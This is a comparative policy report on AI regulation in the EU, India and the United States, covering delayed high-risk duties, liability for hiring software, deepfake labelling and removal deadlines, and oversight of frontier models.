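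The Omnibus eased some of these duties. Smaller companies can file simplified documentation, and the Commission can lift requirements where a product safety law already gives the same protection. The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, though it does not require them to look for bias.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

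The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The National Law Review notes that the Annex III delay covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. By then, companies that had prepared on time had already paid for much of the work.

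The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to supervise companies were not ready. The Act's wording is broad, so a company told to use "sufficiently representative" data needs standards to know which tests would satisfy an inspector. If it follows an official standard, it can presume that it complies. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification, and published the draft for Annex III in May.

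Data protection authorities and civil-society groups objected while the amendment was still under negotiation. According to Foxxe Labs' compliance commentary, *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, the authorities saw the delay as a step backwards, and the groups expected it to weaken protection of fundamental rights.

A more specific concern is that the amendment exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once its first unit is sold, so a company that sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same system for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private customers have no such deadline.

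The original Act had a similar exemption, so the postponement extends it to new Annex III systems introduced during the extra 16 months. A major redesign ends the exemption, so frequent software changes will limit the effect. But the rule also gives companies a reason to put off major redesigns, even those that would make a system fairer. There is a fairly strong case for waiting until standards exist, but a weaker case for continuing to exempt systems sold during the wait once the standards arrive.

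### India's risk categories

India's committee did not draw up a list of high-risk uses. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe six categories of risk:

1. Malicious uses, such as deepfakes or the deliberate corruption of a model's training data.
2. Bias and discrimination, for example when an employer relies on inaccurate data and someone loses a job opportunity.
3. Transparency failures, such as building a system with personal data without the person's consent.
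4. Systemic risks, including disruption caused by market concentration or geopolitical instability.
5. Loss of control over AI systems, to the point where it disrupts public order and safety.
6. Threats to national security, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on infrastructure and autonomous weapons.

The committee also singled out children and women. Recommendation systems can harm children by prioritizing engagement over well-being, and women are the main targets of sexual deepfakes.

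India's six risk categories describe kinds of harm, and no binding duty follows from any of them. The EU's categories set levels of duty, so a European company can look up its product's use and find out what it must do before a sale. One product can also fall into several of India's categories. For example, a biased hiring tool that nobody can explain would fall into at least two.

The committee wanted a more precise risk assessment and classification framework to follow, suited to India's social, economic and cultural conditions. Its evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents, which would draw on local databases that regulators and other authorised bodies ran in a common format. Companies and individuals could report harm in confidence, and companies would not face penalties for reporting their own failures. Analysts would then look for patterns, such as the most common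 harms and their causes.

A good argument for this approach is that a list written in Brussels reflects European concerns, and a bias test designed there might not check for caste discrimination. Evidence from India could also show that some feared harms are rare, which would spare companies unnecessary paperwork.

The committee's action plan, however, lists the classification framework as a short-term task and a working incident database as a medium-term one. If MeitY follows that order, it will have to classify risks before it has the evidence meant to guide that work.

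The database would also miss harms that victims cannot see. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself may report it, but a job applicant whom a model ranks 900th knows only that he didn't get a call. Incident reports will therefore probably include many deepfakes and very little hiring discrimination, however common each is. Audits would help to correct this, but they are voluntary.

It is unclear whether MeitY has finished the classification framework. The Guidelines only call for one, and the government listed no high-risk systems when it described its policy to Parliament in December 2025.

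### The government's claim about high-risk systems

Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics & IT (MeitY), gave that description in a statement to the upper house on 19 December. The ministry's press release, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), calls the approach "risk-based, evidence-led and proportional".

India's Guidelines cannot prohibit any AI deployment, because a company that ignores them breaks no law. They also do not define "high-risk". The committee mentioned health and finance as sensitive sectors, but its glossary of 28 terms has no entry for high-risk AI. The Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies, according to the minister's statement. Nobody therefore has a new power to stop a deployment.

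Existing laws and sector regulators already restrict some risky systems. The RBI's 2022 digital lending guidelines require transparency, consent and accountability when lenders automate decisions, and securities rules on cybersecurity apply to trading algorithms. These restrictions would exist without the committee. The committee recommended requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors and circuit breakers for trading too fast for a person to supervise, but a regulator would have to turn this advice into rules.

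Indian law restricts some high-risk AI systems in some sectors. Hiring is a useful test of how AI is governed elsewhere because it has no regulator equivalent to the Reserve Bank of India. The committee's chart of responsible institutions lists regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecommunications and health, along with several ministries, but not the labour ministry. The omission may be an oversight, since the committee called the chart illustrative, but it leaves employers with no obvious authority to consult.

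### Hiring software in the EU

Suppose a company in Pune sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. It trained the model on past hiring decisions by its customers, who rarely hired people with long career breaks. The model therefore gives lower scores to applicants with such breaks, many of whom are women who stopped work to raise children. The company has not noticed this, and an employer with 2,000 applications interviews the 50 applicants ranked highest.

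In the EU this software is high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. European Commission guidance suggests that leaving the final choice to a recruiter would not exempt it. The guidance denies the exemption to a similar system that ranks candidates for caseworkers at a public employment agency, because the ranking directly affects whom the agency refers to employers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the deciding question is how much the system influences the outcome, even if a human formally decides. Ranking people from their personal data is also likely to be profiling, which rules out the exemption on its own.

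From 2 December 2027, the Pune company would have to meet all the provider duties before selling a new product of this kind in Europe, regardless of where the company is located. A proper check of the training data would have a good chance of exposing the problem with career breaks. The employer would have to train the staff who oversee the rankings and tell applicants about the system, and a rejected applicant could ask how the software had affected the decision.

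Until then the company has none of these duties, and if it sells the product in the EU before the deadline, the exemption for existing systems applies. European applicants still have some protection, though mostly after a rejection. EU equality law already covers hiring practices that put women at a disadvantage without good reason, even unintentionally, and data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone.

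### Hiring software in India

The four statutes that the Guidelines committee listed for AI recruitment tools differ in how well they fit a private employer using software:

- The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act of 2016 bans disability discrimination in general, with an exception for proportionate measures that serve a legitimate aim. Its specific ban on discrimination in employment binds only government establishments.
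- The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act of 2019 is clearer. It covers recruitment by private as well as public employers.
- The Code on Wages of 2019 bans sex discrimination in recruitment for the same or similar work. The government brought the relevant part into force on 21 November 2025, about two weeks after the Guidelines came out.
- The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 is a criminal law. It punishes people for specific acts, such as obstructing a member of these groups from taking a job open to others. A prosecutor would struggle to apply it to a statistical pattern that nobody intended.

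The Code on Wages is the best hope for the women with career breaks. But the software filters on gaps in the CV, not on an applicant's sex, and the Code has no rule on whether a neutral criterion with unequal results counts as discrimination. India's Supreme Court recognised this kind of indirect discrimination in 2021, in a case brought by women army officers. That ruling rested on constitutional rights that bind the state, so a private employer could argue that it does not apply.

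Other applicants have even less legal protection. None of the four laws covers discrimination based on religion, age, language or region of origin, or discrimination against lower castes outside the Scheduled Castes. The Constitution bans several of these kinds of discrimination in government jobs, but it does not apply to most private employers.

More important for this comparison, none of the four statutes requires the company to test its software before selling it, or the employer to tell applicants that software ranked them. The data protection act of 2023 comes closest by requiring that personal data be accurate and complete when it is used in a decision about someone, but software can still score an accurate CV unfairly.

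Voluntary measures could fill part of this gap. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published a standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems. If the Pune company used the standard and compared results for men and women, it might well find its problem. Whether it does so depends on its own sense of responsibility and on whether its customers ask about fairness.

### Hiring software in the United States

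The US has no federal AI-specific duties for hiring software, but its discrimination law is broader than India's. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over. An employer can be liable for a neutral practice that screens out far more women than men, unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Using software that marks applicants down for career breaks could easily fail that test.

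The threat of a lawsuit gives large employers a reason to test software before they use it, although no federal rule requires it. This threat weakened somewhat in April 2025, when Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone. Applicants can still sue on their own if they find out what happened.

New York City goes further with a law, enforced since July 2023, that lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

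Such an audit would probably show that the Pune software favours men. The city law sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish that result and keep using the software, although the published figures would help anyone suing under discrimination law. The audit need not cover age or disability. The city's rules also apply only when a tool's output decides the matter, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion, so an employer can avoid the audit by treating the score as one factor among several.

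Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required companies that used high-risk systems to have risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that it also drops the impact assessments, and links the change to a wider concern about overregulation, also seen in the EU's delay.

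The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), no longer uses the term "high-risk AI" and instead covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions in seven fields: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. Ranking applicants counts as influence if the ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This threshold is much lower than New York City's and closely resembles the test in the Commission's draft guidelines. But Colorado leaves out advertising, so software that shows a job advertisement mainly to men would be high-risk in the EU while falling outside the Colorado law.

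Under the law, the Pune company would give its customer, the employer, a description of the software's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. The employer would tell applicants that it uses such a system, which it could do with a prominent notice on its careers page. If the software contributed to a rejection, the employer would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part it played. The applicant could then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review by someone trained for the task, who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply defer to the ranking.

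The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it may well say that reviewing all 1,950 rejected applicants is not. Applicants can correct facts about themselves but not the score. The law does not require either company to test for bias. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, and following the new rules is no defence against it. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the state's law department to implement the act, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

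The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

| Place | AI-specific duties before the employer uses the software | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Risk management, data checks, documentation, self-assessment and registration by the seller; trained oversight and notice by the employer | From 2 December 2027 |
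| India | None that are binding | No date |
| US, federal | None | No date |
| New York City | Independent bias audit, public summary and notice to applicants | Since July 2023 |
| Colorado | Documentation from the seller and notice to applicants | From 1 January 2027 |

If Colorado's law starts on time, both American laws will apply to hiring software for eleven months before the EU's high-risk duties do. During that period, the Pune company will face more AI-specific rules in Denver than in Berlin or Bengaluru. The EU duties will be much heavier, and they are the only ones in the table that require the seller to check for bias before the first sale. India's position could change faster than Europe's did, because MeitY could publish its classification without waiting for Parliament. But a ministry or regulator with legal powers would still have to attach duties to it.

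## Controlling deepfakes and other synthetic content

India has no AI-specific rules protecting job applicants, but it does have some protecting a woman whose face is used in a fake sexual video. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules, which set out what online services must do about unlawful content, and the changes took effect ten days later. On paper, the amended rules give Indian victims much faster removal than European or American law does.

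The rules bind intermediaries, which handle other people's content. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot company is an intermediary. The Information Technology Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what users post if they meet certain conditions. Many of those conditions are in the IT Rules, so a platform that ignores these conditions may be held liable in court for its users' videos.

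### What India's rules cover

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) define "synthetically generated information" fairly narrowly, as audio, images or video made or altered with a computer that appear real and show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. This covers a cloned voice or a photograph of a politician at a rally that never happened, but not an obvious cartoon or text. Because the definition refers to computers rather than AI, skilled work in an ordinary photo editor can also count.

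The ministry exempted routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, that does not change the material's meaning. It also exempted tools that only improve things like translation or accessibility, and ordinary documents, teaching materials and research that use illustrative content, unless the result is a false document. Blurring faces or number plates for privacy is also outside the definition, according to the ministry's FAQ (MeitY, *IT Act & Rules*). Satire and journalism have no exemption of their own, but much satire falls outside the definition because nobody would think it real.

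The draft released for comment in October 2025, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), was much broader. It covered any "information" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", which could have included a chatbot's written answers, and had no exemptions for editing.

### Labels, identifiers and declarations

India bans some synthetic content even if it is labelled. Services that let people create or share synthetic content must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing anything illegal. The ministry's examples include child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, false documents, material about obtaining explosives or weapons, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. They also include "vulgar" and "indecent" content,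 which is much harder for engineers to define.

All other synthetic content needs a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. Where technically feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) with a unique identifier for the tool that made the content. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata. This applies the techno-legal approach to media, since the file itself is supposed to contain proof of its origin.

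Before a post goes public, large social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is. The threshold for a large platform is five million users, according to a newspaper explainer reproduced as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). A platform that knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that breaks the rules has failed in its due diligence and can lose its safe harbour.

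The final text requires labels to have "prominent visibility" but gives no percentage. The October draft required a label to cover at least 10% of the visual display, or the first 10% of an audio clip. A law firm's summary, Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, correctly explains that the ministry dropped this requirement, while the legal education site LawSikho wrongly presents it as current law. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), which followed on 26 February, only fixed references to the criminal code. Companies therefore have more freedom to design their labels than under the draft, but less certainty about whether a small one is enough.

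In other respects the final rules are stricter than the draft. The draft let companies choose between a label and an embedded identifier, but they now need both. The draft's labelling duty applied to tools that create or alter content, and the ministry extended that duty to services that help people share such content. The list of forbidden content and the shorter removal deadlines were not in the draft. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, complained about the new prohibitions as soon as the rules came out. The two texts support its complaint, because the public consultation covered label sizes but not the provisions likely to matter most for free speech.

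### Removal deadlines

The February amendment cut every deadline for handling complaints and orders by half or more.

| What the platform receives | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
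| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

These deadlines apply to all content, whether or not it is AI-generated. In the ministry's example, a platform that receives a notice at 11 a.m. must disable the video by 2 p.m. An officer of at least Deputy Inspector General rank must authorise any police notice, a rule meant to keep local stations from sending orders on their own.

The ministry also confirmed that a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes content under the rules, even if it uses automated tools. Platforms therefore risk losing their immunity by leaving an unlawful video online, but risk very little by removing a lawful one.

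### The EU's labelling duties and its nudification ban

The AI Act divides labelling duties between the company that supplies an AI tool and the organisation that uses it. Suppliers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though for satire, art and fiction they can do this discreetly enough not to spoil the work. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Unlike India, the EU covers written text and makes an allowance for satire.

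These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave suppliers whose tools were already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The Act does not require private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes to disclose anything, while in India everyone who posts on a large platform should have to make a declaration.

The EU's ban on nudification apps also started on 2 December. It covers AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers other systems, including general image generators, if their suppliers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such output. India also requires safeguards, but only the EU bans the product itself. The ban is only days old, so nobody knows yet whether the apps will disappear from Europe or just move to websites that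 ignore European law.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and state laws

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal duty. The Act does not require labels or cover political deepfakes.

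US states have filled some of the gaps. Most have their own laws against sexual deepfakes, and Tennessee protects people's voices from AI imitation. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to the Indian and European labelling rules. It requires the largest suppliers of generative AI to embed hidden information in their output, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The legislature set those duties to start in August 2026, and large platforms must start showing information about a file's origin in 2027.

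Many US states also regulate election deepfakes, but these laws can conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Littau, 2025) describes a fake image of Donald Trump with his arms around a group of Black women, which the radio host Mark Kaye posted to more than a million Facebook followers. Kaye said he was a "storyteller", not a photojournalist. Many of the state laws and bills that Littau examines would prohibit images like this. Idaho takes a milder approach than a ban. Candidates can sue over synthetic media that misrepresents what they said or did, but the publisher has a defence if the video or audio carried a disclosure, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024). In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws on election deepfakes, one for violating free speech and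 the other for conflicting with the federal law that protects platforms. Indian platforms have no comparable constitutional protection.

### One fake video under three sets of rules

Suppose a man uses an AI app to put a colleague's face into a sexual video. He uploads it to a large social media platform at 9 a.m. on a Monday in December 2026. His colleague finds it and complains at noon.

In India, the app is supposed to refuse to make the video. The platform is supposed to ask the man whether the video is synthetic and check his answer, but if he lies and the software misses it, the video goes online. The woman, or someone acting for her, can then complain directly to the platform without a court order or police report, and the platform has until 2 p.m. to act. If she goes to the police or a court instead, the platform has three hours to act after receiving the order, but the order might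 take days.

The platform may also suspend the man's account, but it must keep the evidence if it does. It can disclose his identity to the woman who complained if other laws allow this. Large platforms must use automated tools to find exact copies of content they have removed under a court or government order, but her complaint may not trigger that duty, so she may still have to look for copies herself.

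In the EU, the app has been illegal since 2 December. The AI Act does not punish the man for private use, so his punishment depends on national criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to make sharing such videos a crime by June 2027. The woman sends the platform a notice under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The notice should include the link, an explanation of why the video is illegal, her contact details and a statement that she is acting in good faith.

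The Digital Services Act sets no deadline in hours. The platform must deal with her notice in a "timely" way, and once it knows about the video, it must remove the video "expeditiously" or risk liability. An organisation that the authorities recognise as a trusted flagger can report the video for her, and the platform must give that report priority. The platform normally has to explain a removal to the uploader, who can appeal, and the woman can appeal if the platform leaves the video up.

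In the US, no federal rule would have required the app to refuse. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the woman has to send the platform a signed request with enough information to find the video, her contact details and a statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has until noon on Wednesday to remove the video. It must also look for identical copies, even without a court order. The Act does not give the man a way to contest the removal, which matters little here but would matter to someone whose lawful video a stranger had reported.

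The 46 hours between the Indian and American deadlines can make a big difference, because people can download and repost a video many times in an afternoon. But a deadline only helps if the website obeys it, and a small foreign site that makes money from such videos might ignore all three sets of rules.

### Over-removal and unreliable labels

Critics of the Indian rules worry most that platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe. Newsreel Asia's *From the Editor’s Desk* argues that whether something is illegal in India often depends on context, such as satire, journalism or local meaning, and that a three-hour limit encourages platforms to remove content when in doubt. A user may then wait much longer to get a post back than the platform took to remove it.

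This objection is much weaker for intimate videos than for political ones. A reviewer can usually recognise a sexual video quickly, and the public loses almost nothing if the platform removes a lawful one by mistake. But the reviewer may need a lawyer and a translator to judge an official's order against a video mocking a minister. The ministry could have kept the 36-hour limit for such orders and still given victims of sexual deepfakes a two-hour removal limit.

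The government has defended the rules mostly by citing the danger of deepfakes. The junior minister Jitin Prasada told the lower house of Parliament in August that labels and traceable metadata help users recognise synthetic content and prevent deception, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Another version of the report, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026), mentions two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. MeitY also says the protection for automated removal encourages platforms to act against unlawful synthetic content. That explains why it wanted platforms to act quickly, but it does not help users whose lawful posts are removed.

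The ministry did respond to some concerns by dropping the 10% label, excluding text and adding the exemptions. In its comments on the draft, WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, had welcomed the government's intention to tackle the problem.

Labeling synthetic content also has problems. Large platforms must use detection technology to check what users declare, but Newsreel Asia points out that this technology has limits in a country with so many languages and social contexts. Even accurate labeling can mislead. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* gives the example of a real photograph cropped to give a false impression of an event. It would carry no "synthetic" label, and viewers might trust it more for that reason. An obvious parody might get a label even though it deceives nobody. India's definition mostly avoids the parody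 problem because it covers only content that looks real, but labeling synthetic content doesn't help with misleading real photographs. Embedded metadata is also easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot.

Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* reports another concern, the disclosure of users' identities. A real victim may need the uploader's name to sue, but someone could also pose as a victim to unmask an anonymous critic. The ministry did not specify who should check the claim before the platform discloses the name.

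So far, the best evidence that companies comply comes from complaints that they remove too much content. In *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, Sinha (2026) links the duty to use automated tools to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. The surge suggests that Meta takes the removal rules seriously, but it does not show how many of the restricted posts were unlawful. It is unclear how much of the synthetic content on Indian platforms carries the required label.

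### Challenges in court

Indian courts were dealing with deepfakes before the ministry had any rules on them. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred several websites and sellers from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, face or voice without permission, including through AI. *Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) treats such orders against cloned voices, fake videos and invented endorsements as a form of AI policy made by judges. An injunction can be powerful, but getting one requires a lawyer and usually fame, so the two-hour rule is more useful to everyone else.

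Jain (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake* that a petitioner asked the Gujarat High Court to act on the rise of deepfakes. In September 2026, the Supreme Court paused the proceedings while it considered the government's request that it take over the case.

Other cases concern the orders that start the three-hour deadline. Officials send many of them through Sahyog, a government portal for removal notices. X Corp, which runs the social network X, argued that the government could order removals only under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which has its own procedure for blocking content. The government said Sahyog only helps coordinate action, according to the legal group SFLC.in. The Karnataka High Court ruled for the government in September 2025, and X said it would appeal. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the court's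 reasoning weak, partly because the court held that X, as an American company, could not rely on a free-speech right reserved for Indian citizens.

That obstacle does not affect Kunal Kamra, an Indian comedian who is challenging Sahyog and a 2025 amendment to the IT Rules in the Bombay High Court. Kamra argues that the system lets ordinary policemen order the removal of anything they find objectionable (Benwal, 2026, *'Ordinary Policemen Directing Content Take Down'*). The government had still not replied in July, and the court gave it until July 29 (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). His case does not target the February rules, but if he wins, fewer officials may be able to trigger the three-hour deadline.

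Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools against certain content, and since the February amendment they must use them. Two petitions from November 2026 challenge the use of such tools. The legal news site LiveLaw went to the Delhi High Court after Instagram restricted two of its short videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and on 19 November the court asked the other side to respond (LiveLaw, 2026). Six days later Manu Jain, an official in the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, filed a petition against MeitY, the home ministry and Meta. Jain alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords to block posts, according to *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* (Jha, 2026). This allegation is unproven, but the LiveLaw case shows that restrictions can reach ordinary reporting about the courts.

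Users may find out more often who ordered a removal. The rules do not require anyone to tell them, but in October a High Court held that natural justice requires notice to the affected user, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Without notice, users can hardly appeal, because they cannot tell whether a court banned their post or a filter caught it by mistake.

### Whether the rules are light-touch

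India's labelling rules fit the "light-touch" description fairly well. They do not require a licence or official approval, they exempt routine editing, and they address a known harm, in line with Mohanty's exception for deepfakes. The EU's labelling duties are wider, and its ban on nudification tools is tougher on the companies that make them.

The removal rules are much harder to call light-touch. They apply to all unlawful content, and their tightest deadlines are far shorter than the American one. The EU is stricter about terrorist content, which platforms must remove within one hour of an official order, but the Digital Services Act sets no such limit for unlawful content in general. The declaration requirement covers every upload to a large platform, including unaltered videos. India may be an easy place to do business for companies that make AI models, but probably not for those that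 host other people's posts.

The ministry has also sought more power over platforms. On 30 March 2026 it published another draft amendment, which it called "clarificatory and procedural". One provision would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) warns that the draft could expand censorship and weaken privacy, and Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) calls for its immediate withdrawal. In August an official said the ministry might issue the provision on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

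The government still uses advisories often. In November it sent streaming services and news sites an advisory covering nine subjects, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). If the March provision had been in force two years earlier, MeitY could have threatened to remove safe harbour from platforms that ignored its demand to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models.

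## Overseeing the most powerful general-purpose models

None of the three governments requires a licence before a company releases a powerful AI model. India dropped its permission rule in March 2024, the EU relies on duties and later inspection, and a US executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days after Donald Trump signed that order, his administration forced one of the most capable models off the market.

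A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, so its developer cannot foresee every product that others will build on it, which makes it hard to decide what the law should cover. Some people would regulate models, while others would regulate uses, partly to leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe this dispute in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and argue for regulating large developers as companies instead. The EU mostly regulates models, California and New York mostly regulate large developers, and India regulates uses.

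### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Providers outside the EU usually have to appoint a representative there.

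The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold.

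The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less dangerous than the figure suggests, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold. Both options are useful because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The main advantage of using computing power is that a company knows the figure before anyone has tested the model.

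Providers of systemic-risk models must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, without undue delay

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter focuses on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs agrees to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. It also agrees to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to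 sign.

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with mandatory duties. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and has promised them "increased trust". Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. LawAI also notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems rather than models, so it is debatable whether a cybersecurity breach at a developer counts. The Commission thinks it does, and LawAI finds this convincing, but a court could disagree.

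The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. This can include access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

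### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, so it would not cover the model in the calculation above. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. This matters because the most advanced models may run inside a company for months before the public sees them.

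SB 53 prescribes no tests and lets each company choose its own methods and thresholds. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework or misleads the public. These frameworks resemble the voluntary commitments that India's committee favours, but violating a framework is illegal. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law drops the prohibition and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

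New York remains stricter than California in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Neither state can order a developer to hand over a model for testing before release, and Congress could still preempt both laws.

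### Federal testing by agreement

The US government tests models with the developers' consent. On 5 May 2026 it announced that several leading companies had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to new models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. EY adds that the White House had shelved an earlier draft of its June order because officials and companies worried about the effect on innovation.

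Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

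The order limits this review to cybersecurity. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although the EU's Code and both state laws would require its developer to consider the risk of biological weapons.

### The limits on access in June 2026

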